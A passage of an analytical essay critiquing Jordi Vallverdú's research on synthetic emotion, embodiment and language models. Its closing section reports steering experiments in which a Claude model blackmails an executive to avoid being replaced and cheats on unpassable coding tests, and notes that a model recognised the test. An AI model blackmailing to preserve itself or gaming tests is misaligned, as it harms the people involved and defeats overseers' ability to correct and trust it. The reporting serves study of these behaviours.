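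It is also unclear whether the simulated state was fear. They describe the experiment as dopamine neuromodulation of fear, but dopamine is also high in anger, joy and interest. If we count serotonin and noradrenaline, which the model leaves out, as low, the burst of dopamine does fall in the fear corner. But nothing dangerous had happened in the simulation, and there was no plan for the fear to interrupt.

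Testing the performance claim requires giving the system a task, which Vallverdú and colleagues did not do. They also did not compare the system with a version without emotion. Emotion and cognition are a single structure in the design, so there is no emotion module to remove, but an experimenter could hold the simulated chemicals at constant levels in one copy, let them vary in another, and give both copies the same problem. If the second copy did no better, the changing levels would be adding nothing to its performance on that problem.

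The test also does little to support one of the advantages they list for NEUCOGAR, that it does not require simulating a whole brain. So far they had shown the mechanism working only inside a simulated piece of brain, and had not shown that simulated dopamine improves how an ordinary program runs.

### All three neuromodulators

Dopamine alone cannot distinguish the eight emotions. Adding serotonin would cover the four with low noradrenaline (shame, fear, disgust and joy), and adding noradrenaline would complete the cube. In *Bio-plausible simulation of three monoamine systems to replicate emotional phenomena* (2018), Leukhin, Talanov and colleagues, including Vallverdú, modelled all three neurotransmitter systems of a rat's brain in NEST to try to reproduce all eight emotions. They found that dopamine and noradrenaline increased the computational resources used to calculate an emotional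 state, while serotonin decreased them.

The serotonin finding appears to conflict with the 2016 mapping, in which serotonin makes the processors busier. In 2016 the researchers tested only dopamine, so serotonin's effect was still an assumption. If the two studies are about the same quantity, the later simulation shows that the assumption was wrong.

However, the mapping can be read as a rule for how hard a machine should work in a given emotional state, whereas the 2018 result concerns how much work it takes to calculate the state itself. A state could take little work to calculate and still make the rest of the machine work harder. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also means that the 2018 simulation did not test the mapping.

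Leukhin and colleagues present their work as a validation of Lövheim's cube, a hypothesis about which chemical levels go with which emotions. Measuring how much computing each chemical mixture takes cannot confirm the hypothesis, because the mixtures Lövheim labels joy and disgust could need different amounts of processing even if both labels were wrong.

In his 2019 summary for UABDivulga, Vallverdú concluded that AI and robotic systems could use such mechanisms to manage their own resources efficiently. Operating systems already have schedulers, which divide a computer's time among its programs. To support his conclusion, researchers would need to show that simulated brain chemistry divides the time better than a scheduler does, even after accounting for the computing resources the simulation uses. Vallverdú wrote that the simulation carried out various "tasks", but his examples are the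 use and distribution of computing resources, memory distribution and storage. These measure how a computer is running, and a machine could score high or low on any of them without solving a problem.

Moving NEUCOGAR into hardware would not by itself close this gap. In *Modeling Inhibitory and Excitatory Synapse Learning in the Memristive Neuron Model* (2017), Talanov, Zykov and colleagues proposed using memristors to build NEUCOGAR's three chemical pathways into a robot. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, which makes it useful for imitating connections that strengthen or weaken with experience.

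Talanov, Vallverdú and colleagues (2022) returned to the architecture in *Neuropunk Revolution. Hacking Cognitive Systems towards Cyborgs 3.0*, a wide-ranging review of ways to connect machines with nervous systems. They describe the mapping differently than in 2016, linking dopamine to memory distribution, previously assigned to noradrenaline, and serotonin to learning and storage, without mentioning processor use. The new description fits the 2018 finding slightly better, but they do not explain the change, and their account of NEUCOGAR includes no new experiment.

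The same review contains a prediction that would be easier to test. Talanov and colleagues suggest that a robot's pain system should include an alarm that affects learning and memory as well as immediate reactions, and that this should make the robot more durable and stable. Researchers could send robots with and without the alarm over rough ground and count the breakdowns. The idea resembles the Panic Room, but adds a body to protect and a memory of what went wrong.

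### Hormonal computing

In *Hormonal computing* (2023), Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues extended the approach from neuromodulators to hormones. A nerve signal travels quickly along a fixed route, while a hormone usually spreads more slowly through the blood and reaches most of the body, though only cells with the right receptors respond. Vallverdú and his colleagues proposed computers that use both kinds of communication. A fast signal from one node can excite or inhibit another, and a slow message can accelerate or suppress it.

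The proposal closest to Vallverdú's thesis about emotion is a programming language with hormonal commands. Each of these would change the weight of many other commands at once, so the same line of code could have a different effect depending on the state of the whole program. This would combine emotion with cognition more directly than measuring how busy the processors are, because it could change what the program does. Vallverdú and colleagues offer it as a direction for research.

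They also describe systems that other engineers had designed. In one, Wilfried Elmenreich and colleagues used three kinds of artificial hormone to divide tasks among processors. An "eager value" indicates how suitable a processor is for a task, a suppressor discourages it from taking the task, and an accelerator encourages it. The system needs no central controller and can reorganise itself, provided that hormone values stay within certain bounds. This is some evidence that broadcast signals can help a machine coordinate its work. It supports the thesis about emotion only if such signals count as emotions, and the engineers could describe everything the system does as task allocation.

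Vallverdú and colleagues base their own design on a directed acyclic graph with weighted connections. This is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which following the arrows from any node never leads back to it. They say such graphs capture the feedback cycles of hormones, but a graph without cycles cannot contain a feedback cycle.

Their own example, the regulation of thyroid hormones, shows the problem because its arrows lead from the pituitary gland to the thyroid and back again. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, stimulates the pituitary to release thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). TSH makes the thyroid produce its hormones, which suppress further activity in the hypothalamus and the pituitary.

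A standard fix is to unroll the loop over time by giving each gland a separate node for each moment. The pituitary at noon affects the thyroid at one o'clock, and the thyroid at one o'clock affects the pituitary at two. Every arrow points forward in time, so the graph has no cycles. This suits the paper's equations, which already include delays, but the graph then has to represent moments as well as glands.

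The equation for the thyroid has another problem. Vallverdú and colleagues set the level of thyroid hormone at 2<sup>−TSH</sup>, where TSH is the amount of thyroid-stimulating hormone the pituitary released earlier. One unit of TSH therefore gives a thyroid hormone level of 1/2, and three units give 1/8, but they describe TSH as increasing thyroid hormone. The minus sign would suit the return half of the loop, where thyroid hormone suppresses TSH.

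A more recent system handles a slow internal state without these difficulties. *Bounded Adaptive Sensitivity Through Bio-Inspired Digital Hormone Regulation* (2026) describes traffic-monitoring drones that keep a "stress hormone" value between 0 and 1. At each step, a hazard adds 0.10 to the value, and 0.5 per cent of the existing value drains away. Eleven consecutive hazardous steps would raise it from zero to its maximum, but it would then take about 138 steps without hazards to fall by half. A dangerous stretch of road therefore still affects the drone's sensitivity after a brief quiet spell. The loop is the same as the Panic Room's, except that past events affect it for longer. The designers say they use the hormone names only as labels.

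Most of the detailed design in *Hormonal computing* is for people with complete spinal cord injuries. A control unit first makes tiny capsules near the spinal cord release drugs such as quipazine. After a short delay it stimulates the cord electrically, and after another delay it stimulates the leg muscles in a walking pattern. Sensors measure muscle activity, force and drug concentration so the unit can adjust its timing. The design is meant to help the spinal cord rebuild the circuits that produce walking.

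Vallverdú and colleagues also suggest that hormonal computing may help analyse pain from the way patients walk, a task for which Mohammad Mahdi Dehshibi and colleagues had used a neural network. They think hormonal computing could be more accurate than such networks because it can incorporate knowledge of physiology, but they leave the evidence to future research. The machine would only classify the patient's pain, not feel pain itself.

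The walking system has even less to do with the thesis about emotion. If it worked, it would be a valuable treatment and good evidence that the timing of drugs and electrical stimulation matters. But its slow chemical messages act on a human spinal cord, and a control unit could send them on schedule without having any emotional state.

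## Bodies, computation and the challenge from language models

Most of Vallverdú's designs are programs with no body to protect. This is surprising, because he supports embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in a world.

In *Emociones sintéticas*, Casacuberta and Vallverdú divide AI research between two hypotheses. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, defended the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system that manipulates symbols according to rules has all it needs for general intelligence, whatever its hardware. Brooks opposed it with the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that a machine's intelligence must develop from its own sensing and acting in the physical world. A chess program plays the same game whether its pieces are wooden or drawn on a screen, but a robot crossing a room has to handle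 physical obstacles such as a rug. Casacuberta and Vallverdú's plan to build emotion up from pain and pleasure puts them on Brooks's side.

In *Embodying cognition*, Casacuberta, Ayala and Vallverdú say that algorithmic AI has had decades of success, but they think it has reached its limits. They argue that researchers who want to understand natural intelligence should move from "platform-free" algorithms, which run on any hardware, to agents with bodies and surroundings. They adopt a version of enactivism, the view that intelligence lies in an agent's continuous interaction with the world, and pay particular attention to the shape of the body.

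A body's shape and material affect how much control it needs. A robot hand with soft rubber fingers can pick up an egg on a crude command to close, because the rubber gives way, whereas a steel hand needs good sensors and careful control. Some researchers describe this as the body doing computation for the brain. *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) examines four such cases in animals and robots and finds the description misleading, because the body usually just makes control or perception easier. Real computation by a body is rare, but it occurs in reservoir computing, which uses a physical system's complicated response to an input as part of a calculation.

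Enactivists can accept this because they never claimed that intelligence is computation. But a body can make a task easier without being necessary for it, since the steel hand can pick up the egg too. Vallverdú has also broadened his own idea of a body. In *Cross-Embodied Cognitive Morphologies*, Vallverdú (2022) objects that most researchers treat cognition as enclosed in one body with clear boundaries, when a machine might keep changing its shape.

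### Cognition in a slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons. Engineers have used it as a living component that senses, moves and computes. In *Slime mould*, Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017) wanted it to be regarded as a "creature of thoughts", and they based a theory of minimal cognition on its biology, its physics and the systems that regulate it. Their principles include Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental capacity when a lower one is enough. A critic could use the same rule to argue that biochemistry is enough to explain what the slime mould does.

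If the slime mould thinks, it counts against the claim that intelligence requires emotion. In 2010 Casacuberta and Vallverdú wrote that creatures with a complex nervous system seem to have emotional states, at least pleasure and pain. The slime mould has no nervous system, so it may be a case of cognition without emotion. Vallverdú could reply that its movement towards food is a proto-emotion, but that would make the claim trivial again. He could more plausibly say that minimal cognition falls short of intelligence. The example still shows that having a body and having emotions are separate requirements, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

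### Vallverdú's position on computation

Vallverdú and colleagues designed NEUCOGAR for ordinary computers, and their experiment assumed that thinking either resembles computing or could take the form of computing. Yet in 2016 they wrote that the neuroendocrine system, the nerves and glands that regulate the body, "may not be a Turing Machine". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation that can, in principle, compute anything an ordinary computer can. They seem to lean here towards denying that a computer could have emotions, as someone who thinks that minds need bodies might.

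The two positions are compatible. A pendulum isn't a Turing machine either, but a program can calculate its position as accurately as anyone needs. Vallverdú and colleagues accept that they may never model the whole neuroendocrine system, and look for parallels useful for specific purposes.

Their remark would be an objection to the computational view of mind, on which thinking is information processing that any suitable hardware could carry out, only if they showed that glands do something no program could even approximate and that thinking depends on it. They don't try to show either. They object to designers leaving emotion out, and they are willing to add it with software.

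Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, made the same complaint but was much less interested in bodies. Vallverdú and colleagues count his book *The Emotion Machine* among the groundbreaking works on emotion in computers. Minsky held that emotions are ways of thinking. He pictured the mind as a large collection of resources, and each emotional state as the result of switching some on and others off. Anger, for instance, switches on speed and force and switches off caution. A program could do the same if it had several ways of tackling a problem and could switch between them.

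NEUCOGAR is closer to Minsky's approach than to Brooks's robots, because it too makes emotion part of the structure of thought. But Vallverdú and colleagues copy the brain's chemistry and hope that useful ways of thinking will follow, whereas Minsky starts from the ways of thinking, so his design needs neither dopamine nor a body. It also avoids NEUCOGAR's gap between processor load and the machine's goals.

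### Meaning without a body

Casacuberta and Vallverdú linked the physical grounding hypothesis to research on simulated neural networks, and the symbolic hypothesis to logical structures. Language models fit neither hypothesis. They are neural networks, but they learn mainly from text and have no bodies.

Vallverdú and Redondo nevertheless credit such models with "operational understanding". The two draw on coherence-based semantics, which explains meaning by the relations among words. Their opponents raise the symbol grounding problem: someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more unknown words. John Searle makes a similar point with his Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Vallverdú and Redondo reply that the models do well in medical licensing exams, communication across languages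 and policymaking, and describe them as disembodied yet effective cognitive systems.

The exam results support the word "operational", but they don't refute Searle, because he already assumes that the room's replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument against him therefore has to rest on coherence. Coherence alone is weak evidence of a connection to reality, since a well-planned fantasy novel is coherent too. What a model learns about medicine fits real patients because the people who wrote the textbooks had examined patients.

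Vallverdú makes much the same point in *Discussion with Jordi Vallverdú #1*, a recorded conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. He calls himself "pro-embodied cognition" and suggests that language models are "like second-hand approaches to human cognition". In his view, human bodies shape how people think and write, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people picks up those effects. He concludes that the systems are embodied, although he and Redondo had called them disembodied.

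Levin offers a comparison from biology. A trained caterpillar keeps some memories of its training after it becomes a moth or butterfly, even though it now flies and wants nectar instead of crawling and wanting leaves. Something learned in one body can therefore be useful in a very different one. But the insect still has a body and gets hungry, so the comparison supports the transfer of knowledge to a language model without showing that needs transfer too.

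Levin also suggests that a model on a server might have a kind of body in a space people cannot picture, much as cells navigate a range of chemical states. This notion of a body is too broad to help the embodied view. If moving through a space of chess positions gave Deep Blue a body, then Newell and Simon's programs had bodies too.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model has a "textual embodiment" in the writing it learned from, but no biological body and no senses or limbs. They call it "a library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent, partly because it does not produce its own goals or sustain itself through its own activity. They accept that such systems match or beat people on many tests, so their objection concerns autonomy more than competence.

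Language models have only second-hand embodiment, through text written by people with bodies. Their success is therefore compatible with one version of Vallverdú's view, that intelligence could not have arisen in a world without bodies. It weakens the version that matters to an engineer, that a machine needs its own body. Someone who has never been to Lisbon can learn the city from guidebooks well enough to direct a tourist to the castle, though somebody had to walk those streets first. If a machine can likewise get what it needs from text, its designer doesn't have to build it a body.

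None of this settles anything about emotion, because Vallverdú and Redondo's claim is about understanding the word "fear", which is different from being in a state that overturns one's plans. In the conversation, Vallverdú still says that feeling and thinking are connected and that people are not like Mr Spock. He asks how a cognitive system can "feel reality", and ties this to the physical design that determines what counts as information for it. A thermostat's design might also determine what counts as information for it, so this gives little guidance on which machines would have emotions.

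Damasio, the neurologist whose patients Casacuberta and Vallverdú relied on, co-wrote a paper whose case for bodies bears more directly on emotion. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external embodiment, which is acting in the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state, as a body regulates its temperature. It argues that models that handle images as well as text need both.

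Kadambi and colleagues' most vivid example is a display in which a few dots mark the joints of a human figure. People recognise the figure easily, but one model mistook a slightly rotated version for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also has no body, did markedly better than Gemini 2.0, though still imperfectly. Kadambi and colleagues accept that existing tests cover only external embodiment, so the failures cannot show that a missing internal state caused them. They have somewhat better evidence from simpler learning agents with simulated needs, which behaved helpfully only when their internal states were linked. But this result concerns cooperation, which an agent does not need in order to be intelligent.

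### Theorems from systems without designed emotions

By late 2026, AI systems had abilities much harder to dismiss than Deep Blue's. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. These formulas look almost the same. There are fast ways to find the determinant of larger tables, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications required for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

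Neither company built its systems around an emotional architecture. In 2016, Vallverdú and colleagues wrote that deep learning was finding new connections between data but no new ways to deal with data, which they expected emotional architectures to supply. A proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than four decades is a strong counterexample. Vallverdú seems to have changed his mind about this too, since he tells Levin that people working with the new AI are discovering new heuristics.

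Vallverdú could still reply that an emotional alarm is of little use in proving theorems, where nothing is urgent. With that reply he could still argue that a delivery robot needs emotion, but he would have to give up the claim that there is no intelligence without it. The same systems also write software and hold conversations, so Casacuberta and Vallverdú's objection to Deep Blue, that it was good at only one thing, does not apply to them.

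A better reply is that a system may have emotions nobody designed. Training it on human text and then with rewards could have produced them.

### Emotion representations in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. For each of 171 emotion words, they had it write 1,200 short stories about a character who experienced that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some further cleaning, this gave them a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, called an emotion vector. The researchers could measure how strongly a vector appeared while the model processed other text. They could also strengthen or weaken the vector, which they call steering.

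The vectors respond to what a situation means. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical.

Steering changed which activities Claude chose. The researchers asked it to pick between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose a "blissful" activity over one that had the same score before steering about 77 per cent of the time, and a "hostile" activity about 15 per cent of the time.

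The effects on misconduct were larger. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to lose its place to another system, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. A little more "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and a little less "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering either vector the other way brought it down to zero. (These trials used an early version of the model, because the finished one was too good at recognising the test.)

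Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. Strengthening it sometimes led Claude to cheat even though its written reasoning remained calm.

These results partly fit Vallverdú's account. Internal states with emotional content regulate what the system does, and they seem to come largely from human writing, so Claude may have both emotion and embodiment second-hand. The results fit less well with his early reduction of emotion to a positive and a negative signal, because strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer. Strong anger also reduced blackmail, apparently because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

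The experiments measure preferences and behavior, so they do not show that the vectors make Claude more intelligent. Researchers could test this by suppressing a wide range of the vectors and checking whether the model solves fewer problems.

Claude offers something close to the controllable, observable model of emotion that Casacuberta and Vallverdú wanted in 2010. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, writes in its comment *How emotions affect LLMs* that it is debatable whether anyone can learn about emotion in biological brains from such a model, but that there is much to learn from the methods of analysis.

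### Do the representations amount to emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that these states are emotions even in the functional sense. They ask whether a system interprets situations according to context, and whether this interpretation reorganises how it processes everything else. They do not require a body, a face or conscious feeling. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and they get ready to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the fear.

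They judge that Claude partly succeeds at interpretation. It picks up emotional significance flexibly, but its vector for each emotion is consistent, whereas brain-imaging studies have found that the same human emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. They suspect that the vectors represent what emotion words mean. If they are right that human emotions normally vary in this way, this is also a problem for NEUCOGAR, which relies on Lövheim's cube, because the cube gives each emotion one fixed mixture of chemicals.

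Their second objection is more serious. Claude performs the same fixed sequence of operations each time it produces a piece of a word, and they say an emotion vector influences the result just as any other feature of the context would. They find no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting change in motivation.

Some of these claims go further than the evidence. A language model already gives some earlier words more weight than others, depending on the content, and researchers could check whether strengthening "afraid" concentrates that weight on the threat. The time a decision takes can also vary, even if the model does a fixed amount of work per word, because it can write a long or short deliberation before it acts. On motivation, Goldenberg and Gross themselves say that emotions change how probable an action is, and a rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent is a large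 change of that kind.

Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger case about duration. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story. They found no convincing evidence of a signal that stayed with one speaker throughout. Claude can recover an emotion from the earlier text when it needs it, but this is closer to consulting a record of fear than to staying frightened. Goldenberg and Gross think a machine could meet their standard without being biological. They compare it to a crowd under threat, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up although the fear is spread over many bodies.

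Their standard is close to Casacuberta and Vallverdú's own definition of emotion as something that readjusts goals and plans. If Claude doesn't meet it, then a system can converse, write software and reason about medicine without emotion. If Claude meets it, intelligence may still need emotion, but Claude acquired its emotions from human text and ordinary training, without simulated dopamine or a body.
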